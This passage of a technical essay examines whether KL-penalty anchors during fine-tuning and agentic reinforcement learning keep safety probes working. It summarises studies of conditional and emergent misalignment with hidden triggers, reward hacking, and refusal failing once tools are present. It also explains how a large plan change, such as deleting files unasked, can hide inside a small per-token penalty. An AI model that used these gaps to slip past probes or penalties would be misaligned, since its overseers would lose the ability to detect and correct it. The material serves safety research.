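where $k$ is larger than $v \cdot h$ ever gets in either direction. In chat, $m$ is 0, so both neurons receive negative inputs and output zero. With tools present, $k$ cancels and $a - b = v \cdot h$. If the block adds $-2(a-b)\,v$ to the residual stream, it reverses the concept in every tool context and changes nothing in chat. An original probe that reads along $v$ with an AUROC of 0.87 would keep that score in chat and fall to 0.13 in tool contexts.

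The KL divergence on a chat pool is exactly zero in this example. The two neurons receive no gradient from chat, since ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so the anchor can't undo the change at any value of $\beta$. Most current models use smoother functions than ReLU, and their markers for tool use are unlikely to separate it from chat this cleanly. In such models, the change would slightly affect chat outputs, and the anchor would penalize that effect.

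The construction doesn't show that training would build such a switch, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that ordinary fine-tuning can produce similar behaviour. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

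Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues comes closer to an anchor on chat, because it mixed benign chat into fine-tuning data containing insecure code. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time when a system prompt asked it to format its answer as a Python string. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 2.1% even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix.

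They did not compute a KL divergence from a reference model, but GPT-4.1 itself had written the benign answers. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) point out in *InstructReplay* that training on tokens sampled from the reference model gives, on average, the same gradient as forward KL. So the benign part of the mix probably acted much like an output anchor on chat, and kept chat almost clean while contexts resembling the code data changed a lot.

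In a third experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Misaligned answers became very rare, but they were still about ten times as common with the Python prompt (0.41% of answers) as with the plain questions. The researchers note that MacDiarmid and colleagues had found this kind of context-dependent misalignment in a model after RLHF, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025).

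Chat training after the fact differs from an output anchor because it starts from a model that has already changed and teaches good answers instead of matching a reference. By limited analogy, the result suggests that training on chat can repair behaviour in chat more thoroughly than in other contexts. It can't show how an anchor present from the first step would perform. Dubiński and colleagues also measured only answers, so a probe might have fared better or worse than the behaviour did.

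MacDiarmid and colleagues substantially reduced emergent misalignment with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case. But the inoculation prompt can itself become a trigger for misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues used one while training GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly. When they repeated the prompt after training, the model gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. The rate was 11.7% when the training answers were GPT-4.1's own.

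### How much carries over from chat

Because the weights are shared, an anchor on chat also resists agentic changes that alter chat outputs. How much it resists them depends on how similar the chat and agentic representations are. Suppose a network has a single output $w \cdot h$, where the representation $h$ is $(1, 0)$ in chat and $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$ in agentic contexts. If training changes the weights by $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$, the chat output changes by $\delta_1$ and the agentic output by $\delta_1 \cos\varphi + \delta_2 \sin\varphi$. A strong anchor on chat keeps $\delta_1$ near zero, so changing the agentic output by 1 requires $\delta_2 = 1/\sin\varphi$. When the two representations are at right angles, this is 1, the same distance training would need without an anchor. When they are 10 degrees apart, it is 5.8, and a short run with a low learning rate may never move the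 weights that far.

Carry-over should therefore depend on how much the activations in the two kinds of context overlap. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, and found that the more the activations on training and evaluation prompts overlapped, the more similarly they shifted. A developer could measure the same overlap between the pool and some agentic transcripts before training.

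Chat and tool use share some mechanisms. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes training models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no tool calls in the training data. Harmful tool use fell most in Mistral Nemo 12B, by 61.5 percentage points, compared with 54.8 in Hermes 3 and 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. The method was less selective in Llama 3.2 3B, which also made fewer legitimate calls. Each model had only one run.

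The overlap is far from complete, though. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five off-the-shelf models matching requests, once as chat and once with tools available. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call. The researchers also derived a concept direction for refusal from the chat prompts. In four of the five models, activation along this direction was lower when tools were present, and in all five, lower activation predicted an unsafe call (AUROC 0.76 to 0.86). *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) similarly reports that a refusal direction from chat separates harmful from harmless requests less well once the context includes an agent's role, instructions and tools.

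Nobody had trained these models further, so the differences are not drift. If a probe trained on chat data does badly on an agent's transcripts after the model is trained further, the developer needs to know how the probe did on such transcripts before that training.

Carry-over differed considerably between two experiments with actual output anchors. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code or on subtly bad advice, and computed the KL penalty on the same examples. They then counted misaligned answers to general questions and to questions like those in training.

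| Training data | General questions, no anchor | With anchor | Questions like the training data, no anchor | With anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The general questions were not in the anchor data, but misalignment on them fell by at least 90% in every case. This resembles Elcock and colleagues' finding that an anchor on mathematics and code reduced changes in unrelated behaviour. Part of the effect came from the model learning less from the training data, since misalignment on the topics in that data also fell by 31% to 62%.

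Shi and colleagues found much less carry-over from the task's own texts. They taught three chat models new facts from technical and biomedical documents, and the models began to answer everything briefly. The median answer on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 190 words to 20. The researchers then applied the same forward KL penalty, with the same coefficient, to three kinds of text. The table gives the change in percentage points, averaged over the three models and both subjects.

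| Anchor data | IFEval | Mathematics | Reasoning | Code | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | −28.0 | −36.0 | −30.5 | 15.2 |
| The answers stating the new facts | −43.3 | −12.7 | −23.7 | −21.4 | 14.0 |
| Text the model wrote without any prompt | −14.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −15.9 | 15.6 |
| The model's answers to general instructions | loss of 3 or less | loss of 3 or less | loss of 3 or less | loss of 3 or less | 15.5 |

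Anchoring on the new facts barely protected instruction following and barely slowed the learning of those facts. In Kaczér and colleagues' runs, the anchor limited both learning of the task and its side effects. This suggests that an anchor on the task's own texts sometimes protects other behaviour largely by interfering with the task, while an anchor on general instructions can protect it with almost no interference. The two set-ups differ in too many other ways to be sure.

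The general instructions covered mathematics, code and instruction following, and the tests measured the same three skills. Shi and colleagues therefore show that an anchor carries over to new prompts of a familiar type, but they did not test whether it carries over to an agent in the middle of a long task.

### Robots that forgot only in changed scenes

Carry-over can fail even when the missing contexts closely resemble those in the pool. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) studied Pi0, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. For each of four task sets, they taught it ten tasks in sequence, such as placing a bowl on a plate. While learning each new task, the model also trained on 1,000 stored frames from every earlier one. This method replays recorded demonstrations rather than anchoring outputs, but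 it shares an output anchor's limitation because it constrains the old behaviour only on the stored frames.

In the original scenes, learning later tasks barely changed the model's success rate on earlier ones, with average changes ranging from a loss of 2.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.6. Ruiz and colleagues then changed the lighting, the camera angle, the layout of objects or the wording of the instruction. In these scenes, the average losses for the four sets were 40, 48, 42 and 16 points, and the model had also performed worse there from the start. Success often fell to about zero after one or two further tasks.

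Ruiz and colleagues also used CKA, a similarity score between 0 and 1, to compare the activations that the same frames produced just after the model had learned a task and at the end of training. In the part of the network that processes images, activations for changed scenes drifted at most 0.02 more than those for original scenes. The gap was small but consistent where the network combines images and language, and largest in the part that produces movements. The researchers advise caution about the size of the gap because the recorded trajectories came from different checkpoints for original and changed scenes. CKA also ignores rotations of the activations, so a high score wouldn't guarantee that a probe trained on the earlier activations still worked.

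They then fitted linear probes for the positions of the robot's gripper and the object it was handling. Probes fitted on the original scenes did badly on changed scenes. For the object's position, the median $R^2$ was −1.32 in the combined image and language features and −3.33 in the movement features (anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the average). Probes refitted on the changed scenes usually did much better, so most of the information was probably still there in a form that the original probes decoded incorrectly.

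The study compares two kinds of scene within one checkpoint. The result looks like the relocated concept in the two-unit network, but it doesn't show that a probe that worked in the changed scenes before training stopped working there afterwards. The study also covers only one model and one random seed.

Repetition may explain why the replay protected so little beyond its own frames. Pi0 trained for 10,000 steps per task with four stored frames in each step, so during the second task it trained on each of the 1,000 stored frames about 40 times. The InstructReplay runs used each of their 9,600 saved answers only once, over 300 steps of 32 exchanges. A model that trains repeatedly on the same few contexts can satisfy the constraint on those contexts alone. This explanation is only a guess, and Tang and colleagues did get most of their transfer from a few hundred samples reused several times.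 Still, it is safer to spend computation on fresh contexts than on further passes over old ones.

### Which contexts to include

The pool should contain the kinds of text the developer will use the probe on, in the format the model will receive. For an agent, this means real system prompts, tool specifications and tool results, with some positions deep into a long history. If the probe is meant to detect harmful answers, some of the text should be harmful.

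Rare types of context need more weight than their natural share gives them. One way to do this is to average the divergence within each type first and then across types. With ten equally weighted types, a mean of 0.01 nats limits any one of them to 0.1 nats. The developer should also record each type's divergence during training and check the largest, since the mean can hide a complete change in the model's behavior on one type. Within transcripts, it also helps to average over actions separately from reasoning.

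The source of the answers in the pool also matters. When Shi and colleagues trained on saved answers as ordinary text, without matching full distributions, scores on general tests fell by an average of 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 points with the answers that came with the dataset. An anchor that matches full distributions would penalise imitating someone else's text, but the text still determines the positions at which the anchor compares the two models. The model's own answers cover the positions it is likely to reach, but they will contain few examples of behaviour it rarely shows.

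### When the reference model is a poor target

Adding agentic contexts to the anchor data trains the model to act as the reference model did in those contexts, which may be the behavior the developer is trying to correct.

Kaczér and colleagues tested a simple version of this conflict with algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy on the easiest of these, but with a KL penalty on the same problems the model learned nothing and scored 0%. The model could still learn new material under the penalty. On questions in Faroese, where the untrained model also scored 0%, it reached 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The anchor interfered with learning when the task contradicted what the reference model would confidently do.

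Agent training can run into the same problem. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a penalty for departing from the frozen base model made performance degrade over training and sometimes collapse. Using the current version of the model in training as the reference instead made learning stable, but that reference moves with the model, so it can't keep the model near its starting point. By contrast, *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) reports that for software-engineering agents, keeping the base model as the anchor avoided widespread collapse in most variants.

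The reference model may also be less safe with tools than in chat. Gupta and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B made unsafe tool calls on 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat. An anchor on those contexts would help preserve the unsafe calls. The problem is milder in stronger models. According to *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), giving tools to models that process images and text raised their rate of failing to refuse harmful requests by 5.7 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

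A developer can leave out transcripts in which the reference model behaved badly, or anchor on how that model reads tool results but not on the actions it takes. The reference model can also be a later checkpoint that already behaves well, but then the developer has to fit and check the probe on that checkpoint.

Penalising changes in activations at the probe's layer avoids the conflict more directly, because the later layers can still learn to act differently. Kaczér and colleagues tried a related penalty on the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer. It had almost no effect on emergent misalignment, which was 20.2% with the penalty and 19.8% without it after training on bad medical advice. Misalignment on medical questions barely changed either, so the penalty may have been too weak to limit the change in activations. A developer who uses such a penalty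 should measure how far the activations move on agentic transcripts, and raise the coefficient if they still move too far.

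## KL penalties over long reinforcement-learning episodes

Developers can fill the gaps in a fixed pool by computing the penalty on the agent's own episodes. The comparison then includes the tool results and long histories that the agent encounters in training, so the developer doesn't have to guess them in advance. But an episode can contain tens of thousands of tokens, and a complete change in one important decision barely changes the average penalty per token.

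### Adding up the divergence over an episode

Suppose an agent receives a task $x$ and then alternates between actions $a_t$ and observations $o_t$, such as tool results. Let $h_t$ be everything that came before action $t$. The probability of a whole episode $\tau$ is

$$P_\pi(\tau \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; P_{\text{env}}(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The reference model would face the same environment, so the environment's factors cancel when we divide one model's episode probability by the other's:

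$$\log \frac{P_\pi(\tau \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Now average over episodes that the trained model generates. For a given history $h_t$, the average log-ratio over actions is the KL divergence at that point, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)$$

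An action is a string of tokens, so the same argument splits its divergence into one term per token. Observations affect later terms but add none of their own. *TRACE* (2026), a method for training long-horizon agents, writes its penalty over complete episodes this way. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter version that takes the worst case over observations instead of the average.

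Suppose the reference model deletes a certain file without asking 1% of the time, and the trained model does so 99% of the time. This one decision adds

$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 4.5 \text{ nats}$$

In an episode where the agent writes 50,000 tokens, the average hardly registers it:

| Change | Nats per token | Nats per episode |
|---|---|---|
| One decision goes from 1% to 99% | 0.00009 | 4.5 |
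| Eleven such decisions | 0.001 | 50 |
| A slight change of wording at every token | 0.001 | 50 |

A developer who looks only at the per-token average can't tell eleven reversed decisions from a slight change of wording throughout.

If the trained model always does something that the reference model does in a fraction $p$ of its episodes, the total KL divergence over an episode is at least $-\ln p$. Ten nats are enough for the trained model to always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 episodes. With 50 nats, the limit is about one in $5 \times 10^{21}$, which in practice rules out almost nothing. A small total is more restrictive, since with one nat for the whole episode, behaviour that the reference model shows once in a million episodes can rise to at most about 10% of episodes.

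A cap on the divergence at each position still lets the total grow with the length of the episode. Suppose the cap is 0.1 nats, and the reference model has a 0.1% chance of taking some shortcut at each of 50 turns. The cap allows this chance to rise to just under 4% per turn. The chance that the agent takes the shortcut at least once in the episode can then rise from 5% to about 85%.

### How the loss weighs the penalty

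Averaging over tokens hides a change from anyone reading the training logs, but doesn't necessarily weaken the penalty. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, train agents with a variant of GRPO that sums the reward term and the penalty over all the tokens the agent wrote and divides both by the same count, so the division doesn't change the balance between them. If a developer instead subtracts the mean per-token divergence from an episode's total reward, the penalty in a 50,000-token episode is 50,000 times smaller than if the developer had subtracted the sum.

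Some recipes average within each episode before averaging across episodes. A decision in a 50,000-token episode then counts a tenth as much as one in a 5,000-token episode. Pu and colleagues instead pool the tokens of all episodes, because they don't want to give less weight to long episodes in which the agent recovers from its errors.

It also matters where the penalty enters. According to Lambert, the older algorithm PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss. Write $D_t$ for the divergence at token $t$. The gradient of the expected total has two parts:

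$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\sum_t D_t = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla D_t \;+\; \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) \sum_{s>t} D_s\Big]$$

The gradient of the KL penalty over an episode has two parts. The first pulls the agent toward the reference model in the contexts the agent visited. The second discourages tokens that lead to contexts where the two models disagree. A penalty in the reward can supply both parts, but a penalty differentiated directly in the loss supplies only the first, so it doesn't penalize an early step for the disagreement that step leads to later.

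### Which recipes keep the penalty

Recent agent-training recipes differ on whether to keep a KL penalty. Pu and colleagues keep one towards the base model because their agents practise on a small set of tasks many times over. They trained Qwen3-14B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate everyday applications, with 32 attempts at every task in each of 90 steps. In a single run of each variant, the final test score was 7.0 points lower without the penalty. The two runs learned almost identically for the first half of training. After about step 70, the unanchored model's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, collapsed to 0.038, compared with 0.217 for the anchored model. Its score on development tasks stalled at 81.6, while the anchored model's reached 87.3.

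The KL coefficient in this experiment was only 0.0001. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, so when half the attempts succeed, a success scores $+1$ and a failure $-1$. On that scale, the penalty for reversing a decision is only 0.00045, too weak to stop a change that clearly raises the reward. The penalty probably mattered late in training because nearly every attempt succeeded by then. When all attempts in a group succeed, they all score zero, and only the penalty still has a gradient. For software repair, Pu and colleagues raised the coefficient to 0.01, but the penalty for reversing a decision is still only 0.045.

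Several other recipes include a penalty:

- *Marathoner* (2026), which trains agents for very long tasks, has a reference model and a KL coefficient in its objective.
- *Long-MDR* (2026) averages the KL term for its research agents, whose episodes vary greatly in length.
- *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) strengthens the penalty on low-probability tokens in failed episodes, to stop the model's choices from narrowing too early.
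- *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty or none at all can work better for mathematics.

Other papers drop the KL penalty. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the usual objective over whole episodes but sets the penalty's coefficient to zero, following other recent work. *DeepTool* (2026) also includes a KL term in its formula but lists its coefficient as 0.0, so a formula in a technical report is not evidence that the penalty was active. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a reasoning model for science and mathematics, was trained without a reference model because the two available GPUs didn't have enough memory for two models.

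Pu and colleagues suggest that recipes can drop the KL penalty if they use each training problem only once, because fresh problems keep exploration going. Lambert's *Regularization* describes another possible reason. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that, among the many policies that would solve a new task, on-policy training tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the starting model. That would make the penalty less necessary, but "small" here means small compared with other solutions to the same task, and a hard task may have no solution close to the starting model.

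The reasons these reports give for their choice of KL coefficient concern scores, exploration and memory. A developer who wants a probe to keep working can't assume that a coefficient chosen for those reasons is large enough.

Episodes are already long enough for the arithmetic above to matter. Pu and colleagues allowed up to 50 turns and 32,000 tokens when training on AppWorld, and up to 100 turns and 61,000 tokens at test time. Their software-repair agents trained with up to 80 turns and 36,000 tokens. The token limits include tool results, so the agent itself writes fewer tokens.

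### Contexts the agent stops visiting

Even a strong KL penalty on the agent's own episodes compares only output probabilities, so the network's internals can change while those probabilities still match the reference model's. The penalty also gives very little weight to contexts that the trained agent rarely enters.

Suppose the reference model asks the user for confirmation in 20% of episodes, and training reduces this to one in 10,000. This adds only 0.22 nats to the KL divergence. The model's behaviour after asking could then diverge from the reference by 10 nats and add just 0.001 nats to the expected total. Similarly, once training has made harmful answers rare, those answers can change greatly with little effect on the KL divergence, even though a harmfulness probe has to detect them.

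Estimating the divergence from sampled tokens adds another gap. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the common estimates. OpenAI used the plain log-ratio for InstructGPT. DeepSeekMath used a different estimate, called k3, which also has the correct average but is never negative:

$$k_3 = r - \ln r - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

An estimator that is correct on average is not much help if the average depends on events that never happen during training. Suppose a context has two possible tokens, and the reference model gives one of them a probability of 1% while the trained model gives it one in a million. The true divergence is 0.010. When the trained model samples the common token, k3 is 0.00005. When it samples the rare token, which happens one time in a million, k3 is about 9,990. Almost every sample therefore understates the divergence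 by a factor of 200.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, confirm that this kind of estimate can have unbounded variance. They recommend sampling the text but computing the exact divergence at each position by summing over the whole vocabulary, and they prove that this method never has higher variance than the plain log-ratio. When they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, the exact sums made results more consistent between runs and more often gave the best available trade-off between reward and divergence.

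In the two-token example, the exact sum measures the change as 0.010 every time the context comes up. But once a token has become this unlikely, even an exact reverse-KL penalty does little to restore its probability. The gradient of reverse KL on the rare token's logit has a magnitude of only about 0.000009, compared with 0.01 for forward KL.

Sampling from a slightly older version of the model than the one being updated introduces a further error. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects for this by reweighting each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions, which removes the bias from the gradient.

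### Anchoring only the problems at risk

If a penalty can't easily bring back what the model has stopped doing, it should act early and on the right problems. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, tries this for mathematical reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker scores the final answer. This training often makes a model better on its first attempt but reduces the number of problems it can solve given many attempts.

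Zhou argues that some correct approaches disappear before training rewards them. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. GRPO then gets no signal from that problem, while updates from easier problems keep changing the shared weights. Before a success turns up, those updates may make the correct approach too unlikely to sample.

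The proposed method runs the frozen base model eight times on each problem. If at least one attempt succeeds, it uses the ordinary GRPO loss for that problem. If none does, it applies only a penalty for departing from the base model. The base model failed all eight attempts on about 70% of problems. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems with three random seeds, and measured how many test problems each model solved in one attempt and within 256 attempts.

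| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with per-problem anchoring | 29.0% | 73.0% |

From a separate set of 3,000 problems, Zhou examined those that the base model rarely solved but could be expected to solve given many attempts. After GRPO training, the model failed to solve an average of 654 problems that the base model had solved, compared with 91 with per-problem anchoring.

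Part of this improvement came from simply not training on the risky problems. On the rarely solved problems, the success rate in 256 attempts changed as follows in single runs:

| Training | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | −39 |
| KL penalty on all problems | −18 |
| Stopping at step 300 of 1,000 | −16 |
| Leaving out the protected problems | −12 |
| Per-problem anchoring | +2 |

Leaving the problems out accounts for 27 points of the 41-point gap between GRPO and per-problem anchoring, and the penalty accounts for at most the other 14. Applying a KL penalty to all problems did no better than stopping training early, but Zhou tried only one penalty strength, so a better-tuned penalty might have done better.

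Zhou estimates the KL penalty from the sampled log-ratio, averaged over the answer's length. Differentiating that estimate directly would give only the gradient of the trained model's own log-probabilities, which doesn't depend on the base model. For the penalty to pull the trained model towards the base model, the log-ratio has to act as a negative reward. Zhou also acknowledges that a penalty on the trained model's own samples can't restore an approach that no longer appears in them, and names penalties on the base model's samples as a natural alternative.

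The same idea could help a developer protect a concept. Before training, they could identify the tasks where the concept matters but the reward barely depends on it, and anchor the model more strongly on those tasks. Zhou tested the method only on mathematics, so it is still unknown whether it works for agents.

### When the language of reasoning drifts

Rewards that depend only on a final answer do not directly constrain the reasoning before it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that the language of that reasoning can drift from human language without limit while the expected reward rises or stays the same. The paper defines drift as the KL divergence KL(human ‖ model). Under supervised fine-tuning, drift has a finite limit because the loss keeps the reasoning close to the training examples.

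To test this, they trained three small base models on grade-school mathematics with both methods, using five seeds each. Since nobody can compute the distribution of human language, they measured legibility instead. They gave three other chat models growing portions of a model's reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer the reasoning was leading to.

Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B produced less legible reasoning after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, but Qwen2.5 1.5B's reasoning was about equally legible after either. The result also held between checkpoints with similar scores, so differences in accuracy don't explain it. In one example, a Llama model treated the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog.

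Sullivan and Koller think the models differed because the task was newer to some than to others. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and most of its gain came from learning to stop after its answer, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn new behaviour. This fits the data, but one exception among three models is weak evidence. For Llama and Gemma, models trained with different seeds were also worse at following each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, so they had drifted in different directions. A developer therefore can't necessarily use a second model from the same training recipe to interpret the first.

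An on-policy penalty should limit this kind of drift fairly well, because odd wording is unlikely under the reference model and adds to the penalty at token after token. Sullivan and Koller compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, not runs with and without a penalty, so their experiments don't show how much a penalty would help.

They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could achieve, and conclude that keeping reasoning legible may require giving up some performance. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because under their definition a model drifts even if its reasoning stays the same and it only becomes more certain of its answer. Suppose human solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time. A model that reasons identically but reaches it 99.9% of the time has a drift of 0.37 nats. Raising that to 99.9999% increases the drift to 1.06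 nats but the reward by only 0.1 percentage points.

Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model gives right answers after human-like reasoning on problems people usually get wrong, it must have changed what the words mean. But a model could write clear, correct reasoning that people rarely produce, which would count as drift and still be easy to read. They acknowledge that they haven't tested this theorem and that some tasks may need very little drift. DeepSeek found some independent evidence of a trade-off when penalising language mixing in R1-Zero's reasoning made it more readable but reduced performance.

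### Plans and wording

Some people doubt that a KL penalty restrains what an agent is trying to do. One online forum commenter, offering intuition rather than evidence, thinks the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It stops the model from producing gibberish, but the model can still write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking. Another commenter is more hopeful and suggests that limiting changes in action probabilities during training makes wildly unexpected strategies less likely, unless something similar has already succeeded.

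The experiment by Cohen and colleagues supports the first opinion. They trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student, and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. The Mixtral 8x7B base model played the student and also served as the reference model. Each conversation had 256 tokens and a hard limit of either 10 or 20 nats on its total divergence. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward.

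Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silent turns. After those, the reference model also assigned high probability to silence, because its predictions depend on the conversation so far, and further silence added almost no divergence. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the limit, silence was about as common as before under a 10-nat limit and more common under a 20-nat limit. They advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

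The first attempt used the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. With a penalty large enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything.

Cohen and colleagues point out that a finite KL divergence from the reference model does rule out anything the reference model would never do, and a small enough total divergence keeps rare behaviour rare. But following a different plan adds roughly the same divergence however long the agent follows it, whereas a change in style adds more with every token. Over 50,000 tokens, a change in wording of 0.0002 nats per token adds 10 nats, as much as always following a plan that the reference model follows once in 22,000 episodes. A limit loose enough for ordinary changes in style therefore also allows a very different plan.

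Developers can look for such a plan by recording each episode's total KL divergence and reading the text around the tokens that diverge most. Some of these tokens will reflect only trivial formatting changes. In the transcripts from Cohen and colleagues, though, high-divergence tokens near the start showed where the teacher began to fall silent.

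## How to test whether a representation stayed in place

A probe can fail on a trained model because training moved the concept's representation, because training erased it, or because the probe never worked on that kind of text. Each cause needs a different remedy. To distinguish them, a developer needs the models from before and after training, the original probe, and labelled texts not used in training. The texts should include ordinary chat and agentic episodes, with positive and negative examples of the concept in each. The developer should also decide in advance how much loss of accuracy is acceptable.

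### Compare the outputs on each kind of text

The developer should first compute the KL divergence between the trained and reference models separately on the anchor texts, on chat from outside the pool, and on agentic episodes. A low value on the anchor texts shows only that training satisfied the penalty. The other two values show whether the match extends to new chat and to the agent's own work. The episodes should come from both models, because the trained agent may no longer enter contexts that the reference model often entered. For episodes, the developer should also record the total divergence and the largest single-token values.

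These figures help explain later failures. If the original probe fails on texts where the divergence is tiny, the representation moved while the outputs barely changed, and a larger $\beta$ on those texts is unlikely to help. If it fails only where the outputs also changed a lot, the anchor may not have covered those contexts.

### Run the same texts through both models

Next, the developer feeds identical texts to both models and records the activations at the probe's layer. If each model wrote its own answers instead, the activations would differ partly because the texts differed. For example, a model that has learned to write fewer harmful answers would get a lower average harmfulness score, even if it still encoded each text exactly as before.

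The prompt format has to match too. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on identical plain prompts, and treated comparing a plain prompt with a chat template as confounded. But users will reach the finished model through a template and perhaps a system prompt, so the developer should also run both models in that format. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) similarly scores a frozen probe on fine-tuned models under a plain prompt and three system prompts.

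The activations must also come from the same positions. Laubrock fitted some probes to the positions of the text itself and others to the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms. Training can change the activations at that last position without changing those in the text. Hardware also matters slightly, since one model's answer scores differed by up to 0.10 nats between two types of GPU.

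### Apply the original probe

Before scoring the trained model, the developer should check that the probe works on the reference model with data unlike the probe's training data. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fitted probes for a model's beliefs on 400 samples from each of four datasets. It kept only the layers where AUROC on the training data was at least 0.95, and checked that the probes generalised across datasets before applying them to fine-tuned checkpoints.

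Another useful check is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the words of the text. On XSTest, the best such classifier that Tsatsos tried had an AUROC of 0.73, well below all of his probes. On prompts from other sources, the word classifier scored 0.64 and the probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.67. When a probe is barely better than the word classifier, the fact that it still works on the second model may show only that both models encode the same alarming words.

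The developer then applies the same probe to the trained model, rescaling the activations with the same means and standard deviations as before. Besides AUROC, they should record how many harmful and harmless texts the probe flags at its working threshold, because a uniform shift in scores can change these counts without changing AUROC.

Each of these numbers needs to be compared with the reference model's number on the same texts. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. On the same model, that threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second set. Without the reference model's numbers, a developer could easily mistake a change of dataset for drift.

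Actions from the same episode resemble each other, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole episodes. The intervals also matter when nothing seems to have changed. In one of Tsatsos's comparisons, AUROC fell by only 0.003, but the confidence interval included a loss of 0.045.

### Fit a new probe

A refitted probe shows how much of the concept a linear classifier can still recover, but it can also fit noise. With 4,096 activations per text, a linear probe can usually separate 500 texts perfectly even if their labels are random. Its accuracy therefore has to be measured on held-out texts, with related texts kept on the same side of the split. Laubrock grouped each human text with all the AI texts derived from it, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the topic.

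Laubrock also repeated the procedure with shuffled labels. The held-out AUROC should then be close to 0.5, and a higher value suggests that information has leaked between the training and test texts.

The developer should refit a probe on the reference model with the same data, because a probe fitted on episodes will often beat one fitted on chat when both are tested on episodes, even if the model has not been trained in between. It also helps to apply the trained model's new probe to the reference model, as Laubrock did. If the new probe fails there while the original probe still works on the trained model, the new one may be using a cue that training created.

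A failed refit doesn't prove that the information is gone. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that similarity depends on the capacity of whatever reads the representations, so two that differ under a linear classifier may be equivalent under a more flexible one. The developer should try a small nonlinear probe and other layers, with the same controls, before concluding that training erased the concept.

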